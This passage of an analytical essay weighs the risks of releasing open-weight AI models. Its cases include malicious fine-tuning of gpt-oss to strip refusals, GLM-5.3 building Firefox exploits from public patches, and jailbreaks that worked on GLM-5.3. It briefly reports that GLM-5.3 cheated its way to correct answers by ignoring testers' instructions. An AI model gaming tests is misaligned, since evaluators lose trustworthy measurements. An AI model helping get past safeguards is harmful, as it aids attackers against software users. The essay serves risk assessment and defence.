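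Fine-tuning helped even less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on that set than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on these unless they were given hints.

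The cyber result was weak partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which are general weaknesses of AI agents. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in these areas before release, so further training had little left to improve. The researchers also tried imitating another model's successful attempts and picking the best of several possible next steps. None of their additional methods improved the score by more than four percentage points.

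OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to go ahead. OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the study's design made it harder to reach. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with, which exaggerated its advance over them.

Wallace and colleagues may still have missed the worst case. They say their training data was small and patchy, and that it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having one AI agent delegate tasks to others.

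### How far the baselines have moved

By August 2025, a higher standard than o3 was already available. In July, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached its "High" level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

Open models have since gone well past o3 in general ability without malicious fine-tuning. Epoch AI put o3 about seven points below GPT-5 on its capabilities index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's study.

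These scores cover general ability, and a model can be strong overall but weak in biology. In biology, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both much newer than o3. On short cyber tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. So the conclusion that a fine-tuned open model stays below o3 is no longer reassuring about the best open models. The finding about where the gains came from is more durable, because it helps predict what fine-tuning will add to a model with different strengths. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same speed.

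### What a small budget can add

Researchers had found cheap ways to improve trained models well before gpt-oss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

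A fivefold saving equals about six to 11 months of progress at the frontier, by the conversion used earlier for distillation. This is more than the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates, but the comparison overstates what a downloader can gain today, because developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use. The 2023 figures also come from particular benchmarks, and a technique that helps a model with mathematics may not help it with biology.

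Hacking is a promising skill to improve with little compute, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much someone could improve a model's hacking with eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and allowed no help from stronger models or outside information. They let it make more attempts, take more steps in each attempt, revise its own prompts and working procedure, and train on its own successes. Its score on 36 puzzles from a high-school hacking competition rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level. For example, a 40% relative gain would raise a score from 50% to 70%.

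More attempts are the simplest of these changes to analyse. If a model solves a puzzle in $c$ of its $k_0$ recorded attempts, the chance of at least one success in a random sample of $k$ of them is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{k_0-c}{k}\Big/\binom{k_0}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only failures. With two successes in 12 attempts, the model has a 17% chance of solving the puzzle in one try and a 68% chance in five. The extra tries make a solution much more likely without making the model any better at the puzzle. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts and extra steps both helped significantly, with diminishing returns.

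This works only if the attacker can fail without consequences. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

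Low prices make repeated attempts more attractive. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, the UK's AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so one attempt with Claude costs as much as about 45 with DeepSeek. GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller, at $6.12 against $15.17. On harder tasks, the extra attempts could make up for a lower success rate, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

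But extra computation helps closed models too. AISI gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its main comparison, then tried 50 million on a larger set of tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so the extra computation did not noticeably change the lag in this test. AISI didn't tailor its set-up to the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

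Different starting points probably explain most of why OpenAI gained almost nothing on cyber tasks while Wei's team gained more with far less computing power. Wei's team used an older model with little training as an agent and tested it on puzzles for high-school students. OpenAI's model already did well at that level, and OpenAI measured its gain on professional challenges. Wei's figure also combines training with changes to how people run the model, including repeated attempts, while OpenAI reported those separately. Gains are therefore likely to be easiest for downloaders when a model's developer has left the most training and elicitation undone.

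Fine-tuning may also take less expertise than it used to. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent fine-tunes four language models, which are then scored on seven tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a score of 34.3% for GLM-5.2, against 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. An attacker without machine learning skills could in principle give much of the work to an open model, with no provider to block the request. But the scores are still low, and the attacker would need suitable training data.

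Hardware is less of an obstacle for smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Closed models can also supply training data for open ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of a capability gap in one hazardous domain.

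### What Z.ai added to GLM-5.2 in two months

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that further training can add a lot to an already strong model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the same base model and attributed all of the improvement to further post-training.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code. OpenAI saw only a small cyber gain with gpt-oss and put this down partly to the model's earlier training. But GLM-5.2 was also heavily trained, and Z.ai still found plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI's 264 puzzles were probably too few and too narrow to find that room.

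Z.ai called GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of training it to program. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both explanations could be partly true, since programming and hacking overlap. It's also unclear how much of the gain was new ability. Reinforcement learning works on tasks where the model already succeeds occasionally, so some of the gain probably came from the model succeeding reliably at tasks it could already sometimes do.

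Someone else could in principle have done the same with GLM-5.2's published weights. They would have needed skill and practice environments like Z.ai's, plus a lot of chips, so a government or large company is a more plausible candidate than a criminal gang. GLM-5.3 shows roughly what such a group could add in two months, which a test of GLM-5.2 on release day would not have measured.

Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting attacks completed at least once is a sensible way to measure the worst case, because an attacker may need only one success, but it doesn't show how often the model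 would succeed.

In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored Irregular's instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating on a test can make a model look more skilled than it is, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less dangerous, because an attacker won't care whether the model reached the goal by the intended route.

Z.ai has also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it says GLM-5.3 and its security work found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

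The total, which eWeek reported with the launch, doesn't show how many of the flaws the model found without human help or how many were serious, but it suggests that the same skills are useful to people trying to fix software.

### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

The Firefox browser has provided a more realistic test. When its maker, Mozilla, publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw before users receive the update. Exploiting this "patch gap" used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the strongest closed models.

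*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on this task. They took the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, and gave the model only information that was public when each came out. It produced a working attack on all six. The attacks could have stolen files or saved passwords from a user who merely visited a malicious web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computation. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

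The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six releases. An attacker who had already paid for the preparation would pay only the lower cost for each new version, and Firefox now ships updates every week.

The six successes were also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, and the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on those. Ament and colleagues don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger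 open model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, since Moonshot's early benchmark figures suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

The researchers did no fine-tuning, and the model didn't refuse. They presented the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai's own service nor any other provider blocked it. They supplied a good working environment, time and money, so their result is mainly evidence about elicitation. No one could have predicted from GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench that it could do this to six Firefox releases in a row, or that it would fail against Chrome.

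A closed model had shown similar skills earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches, and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show that it is the better model, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch AI counted whole releases, and one usable flaw is enough to attack a release.

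### When the knowledge was never there

Fine-tuning works less well when the developer has kept the relevant knowledge out of the model from the start, because it then has to teach that knowledge instead of just reversing a habit of refusal, which takes little training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models whose developers had added safeguards only after pre-training. The filtering did not make them worse at unrelated skills.

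OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in pre-training, so its researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction. But after they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well. This isn't much evidence against thorough filtering, because half the text remained and a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker may not gain much by putting the missing text back, since removing it made so little difference.

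Tools weaken the protection filtering gives. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and a model with a web browser can look for it. The browser was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Filtering therefore works best on knowledge that is hard to find online or takes real understanding to apply. It is probably a poor defence against hacking, because a developer would struggle to remove hacking knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

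### From test scores to harm

Most of these gains were measured on tests, and a higher score doesn't translate directly into more harm. OpenAI's biology tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, and nobody tried the model's advice in a laboratory. A novice might fail at lab work for reasons that no written answer could fix. But a model that is worse than experts at finding faults in protocols might still greatly help a novice.

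Cyber tests are more realistic because real attacks also take place on computers. But AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that sets off many can still score well. Epoch AI's attacks ran on real versions of Firefox, which removes some of the doubt about realism, but they ran offline and without real victims. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster, which would reduce the harm from GLM-5.3 without changing its test scores.

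## What a gap in months says about danger

Cybersecurity is the best test of judging danger by a gap in months, because a dangerous skill recently spread from closed models to open ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which does the same kind of work and which anyone can now download. Anyone reassured by the months in between has to believe either that attackers could already get similar help from closed models, or that they couldn't and defenders used the time well.

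### Whether attackers already had the help

The marginal-risk version holds only if an equally capable closed model was already on sale. For most work one was, but this is less clear for building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of it. In a comparison given in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. So most attackers couldn't buy Mythos Preview, one of the closed models most like GLM-5.3 in this skill.

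This version also requires that attackers can get about as much out of a closed model as out of the open one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) helps to test this because it measured ability and safeguards separately. In ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and builds the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI switched off the closed providers' filters for this test to see what the models could do. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

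By that measure GLM-5.2 was far behind, but an attacker doesn't get Opus 4.8 with its filters off. Let $a_c$ and $a_o$ be the closed and open models' scores, and let $r_c$ be the share of tasks that the closed provider's safeguards stop. If the open model refuses nothing, the closed one is more useful to an attacker only when

$$1 - r_c > \frac{a_o}{a_c}$$

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, so the right-hand side for Opus 4.8 is 56%. An attacker who got past its safeguards on fewer than 56% of tasks would do better with GLM-5.2. For GPT-5.5 the figure is 53%. These figures are based on the assumption that points on the test are a fair measure of usefulness. An attacker who needs one complete exploit, and can't use a partial one, might still prefer a few successes with the stronger model.

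CAISI tested the safeguards of the closed models as the public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone hosting it would. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks of up to 300 messages each, so an attacker only needs to avoid stating the purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as the least an attacker could get, because it only changed the prompts, and someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

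Long tasks give a closed provider more chances to intervene. If a filter had a 1% chance of stopping each message, independently of the others, a single question would get through 99% of the time, but a 300-message task would get through only 5% of the time. The real figure for the long task would be higher, because a disguise that gets past the filter once will often get past it again.

Fasano and colleagues' simple techniques for getting past safeguards usually worked on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude, a much larger difference than the marginal-risk version allows. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and determined attackers have got past Claude's safeguards. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that spies had used Claude to break complex attacks into steps and automate 80–90% of their operations. The marginal-risk version is therefore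 more convincing for well-resourced hackers, who can get through a closed provider's defences, than for amateurs.

Even skilled attackers may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open models to find unknown software flaws unobserved, and to fine-tune them to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. These scams need patient, convincing conversation in the victim's own language. If open models can already do that, victims are not protected by the models' lag behind the best closed models in programming.

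### GLM 5.1 and its alleged teacher

A model that trails overall can still be ahead in a dangerous skill. On Epoch AI's general index, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 149.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. Closed models first reached GLM 5.1's level with GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before GLM 5.1 came out on April 7, 2026. Anyone going by the index would have expected Opus 4.6 to be better at hacking.

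Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, found the opposite. He tested GLM 5.1 and Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios built on real vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. To get full marks, a model had to find the flaw and exploit it without human help. Each model tried with a budget of 5 million tokens and again with 25 million, and GLM 5.1 did better. The details of the flaws weren't public, so Z.ai could not have trained GLM 5.1 on the answers.

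Lebovic was responding to the White House's claim that distilled models look comparable only on selected benchmarks. He says critics allege that Z.ai distilled GLM 5.1 from Opus 4.6. If they are right, GLM 5.1 surpassed the model it was distilled from at a skill that matters for security. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which faces the same allegation, also regularly beat Opus 4.6. A much smaller Qwen model beat it in some scenarios, and a compressed version of that smaller model can run on a laptop. The previous generation's small models couldn't complete the evaluation.

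Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Lebovic says they don't represent the models' full range of abilities. If Opus 4.6 declined some steps, its safeguards would explain part of the difference, rather than a lack of skill, though the result would matter to an attacker either way. Lebovic also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1, so American companies still led, but those models came out nine and 16 days after it. On the day of its release, GLM 5.1 may have been better at hacking than any Claude model on general sale. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which may have been better still.

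Public benchmarks would have predicted these results poorly. Lebovic notes that the large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on them but did very badly on his scenarios. A developer that relied on public scores could therefore overestimate one open model's hacking ability and underestimate another's.

Published gaps compare single models, but attackers can also use several together. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 on its own but approached the scenarios differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. If one model solves six of ten scenarios and another solves four, including two that the first missed, someone who runs both can solve eight. People can combine closed models as well, but then they have to get past more than one company's safeguards.

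### How much of a four-month lead is left

The lead-time version depends on how long defenders have between closed models reaching a dangerous level and open models reaching it. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, open models were four months and 8 index points behind, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. If people who download an open model can add the equivalent of 3 points in a dangerous skill through fine-tuning and better tools, the modified model reaches the dangerous level a month and a half before the original would. The lead then falls from four months to two and a half.

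These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a 3-point gain of this kind, and 2 points a month is probably too fast. The calculation depends on how quickly open models improve, because that determines how long they would otherwise have taken to gain the 3 points. The best open model's score rose from 146.5 in December 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 151.6 in April 2026 (Kimi K2.6), or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, gaining 3 points takes 2.7 months. The result also depends on whether the original lead was four months or, by Epoch AI's stricter rule, six.

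| Original lead | Open models' pace | Time that 3 points save | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 points a month | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 1.1 points a month | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.1 points a month | 2.7 months | 3.3 months |

A modest improvement to an open model after its release can therefore erase between a third and two thirds of the lead. The effect is larger when new open models improve slowly, because the same improvement to an existing model is then worth more months of progress.

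A general index may not track the dangerous skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. When one model can jump that far ahead in one skill, an average over many skills is a poor way to estimate when that skill will spread.

The calculation is also unfair to closed models, because their users can improve results with better prompts, tools and larger budgets too. Let $b_o$ and $b_c$ be the points that such work adds to open and closed models, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ their monthly rates of progress. The lead becomes

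$$L' = L - \frac{b_o}{v_o} + \frac{b_c}{v_c}$$

If both kinds of model gain 3 points and improve at the same rate, the two corrections cancel and the original lead is unchanged. The gains may differ, though, because people who download an open model can change its weights however they like, while a closed model's provider decides what fine-tuning to allow. But closed models can gain a great deal from a larger token budget alone, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when Lyptus used a budget of 10 million tokens to rerun the tasks it had failed.

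The restored lead helps defenders only if somebody finds out what the closed model can do. If testers give it a small budget and basic tools, it may become dangerous months before they notice, and defenders lose those months. Thorough testing that reveals the danger sooner therefore helps defenders as much as delaying open models by the same number of months.

Better elicitation of a closed model doesn't help an attacker whose requests the provider blocks, so the second correction belongs in an estimate of how much warning defenders get, but not in a comparison of what amateurs can use.

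### Whether defenders used the time

Defenders got a head start on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By July, Bogaart and colleagues were describing a spike in disclosures after Mythos and signs that AI was finding flaws at scale. This is good support for the premise that closed models can show defenders what is coming.

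The next premise, that defences arrive before open models catch up, has held up less well. Finding a flaw protects users only once a developer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Because of the patch gap, a campaign to find thousands of flaws also gives attackers thousands of hints, unless updates reach users quickly. The first of the six Firefox releases that Ament and colleagues attacked with GLM-5.3 came out five months after the Mythos announcement. Chrome's developers had the same warning, and Chrome withstood similar attacks, so a lead that is long enough for one browser can be too short for another.

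Blanco relays Nathan Lambert's observation that by early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, and critics of open weights should say how many months without a serious attack would change their minds.

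A month is a short time, though, and attackers rarely say which tools they used. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies were using its service. Z.ai has no records of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines. So we would expect fewer public reports about an open model even if criminals used it as much as a closed one.

### How the same weights can become more dangerous

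A model's weights don't change after release unless someone changes them, but the material available for training them improves. Every stronger closed model is a potential teacher for open models that are already in circulation. Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, in which an open model recovered about 40% of a capability gap by training on a safeguarded model's harmless answers, suggests how this could work. If the fraction stayed the same as teachers improved, an open model with ability $a$ would reach

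$$a' = a + 0.4\,(T - a)$$

after training on a teacher with ability $T$. Take an open model at 50, on an invented scale where the dangerous level is 65. A teacher at 70 brings it to 58, which is safe. A year later, a teacher at 100 brings the same weights to 70. A developer who tested the model on release day with the best teacher then available would have found it comfortably below the dangerous level.

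The fraction probably wouldn't stay the same. A small student can't absorb everything a much stronger teacher knows, and Lambert says newer teachers haven't reliably produced better students in reasoning. But Z.ai has shown how much a released model can still improve without a new base model. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in, but it didn't complete any of the long attack scenarios. GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, later completed three of Irregular's 13. Z.ai didn't say that a closed teacher was responsible, so these results don't show where the improvement came from.

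Attackers have little reason to improve an old model while developers keep publishing better ones. Improving old models would matter most if open releases stopped, for example because governments had decided that the next generation was too dangerous. The models already in circulation would then be the best that amateurs could get, and distillation from newer closed models would keep making them more capable. Defences improve as well, so the danger from a particular model could still fall. Defenders could at least find out whether it was rising or falling by repeating the release-day tests whenever a much stronger closed model appears.

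### What the gap is still good for

The best argument for using the gap to judge danger is that it can put an upper limit on what a release adds. Suppose testers remove a closed model's safeguards, draw out as much of a skill as they can, and find that it is still below the dangerous level. An open model must also be below that level if it trails the closed model in that skill by more than later work could add. OpenAI argued along these lines when it compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The reasoning is sound provided the comparison covers the particular skill and includes the effects of fine-tuning. A four-month lag on a general index meets neither condition and can be very misleading, as GLM 5.1 shows.

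The gap also helps forecast when a capability will spread. AISI warned against applying its cyber lag of four to seven months to Mythos Preview, but someone who did so would have expected an open equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived in August. One correct forecast doesn't show that the method is reliable, and Barry's cyber index still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Even so, a hospital or a software company could have planned around the August-to-November estimate.

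If the range holds, a hacking skill that first appeared in a closed model in November 2026 would reach open models between March and June 2027. Defenders should plan for March, since being ready early does them much less harm than being late.

### What a release decision should measure

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should begin with the most dangerous model that other people could make from them. The official tests don't measure this. CAISI didn't test any version with its refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues is a better example to follow. A stronger test would also fine-tune rival open models, use training data from the best closed models, and let several open models work together. It should also leave a margin for later discoveries. A margin of a few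 per cent would be far too small, given what Z.ai added to GLM-5.2 in two months.

The developer should compare the result with a level of danger that it fixed before seeing the scores. That level could be a task, such as breaking into a fully updated browser for less than a certain sum. A fixed level also guards against small increases in risk adding up over many releases, a danger that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Z.ai reasoned in absolute terms when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported. But a threshold is of little use unless crossing it changes the decision, and Z.ai hadn't said publicly what result would make it keep the weights private. Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they later used the model to attack Firefox.

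The developer also needs to know the lag in each dangerous skill. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much an average can hide:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
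| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but well behind in programming and exploits. The models scored about the same in mathematics and science partly because those tests have become too easy to separate the best models. A developer worried about cyberattacks would learn almost nothing from the mathematics and science rows. The table has no test of dangerous biology, so it can't support a decision about that risk.

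Defenders' readiness is the hardest of these to measure, because thousands of other organisations hold the information. For software, a developer or government could track how long fixes take to reach most users, and repeat Epoch AI's Firefox experiment on the programs that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a few months' warning gives their developers time to respond. No comparable update system exists for a new pathogen, and Amodei expects defences against one to take years. So the same four-month gap could justify releasing a model whose only dangerous skill is finding browser flaws, but not one that can help an amateur make a virus.
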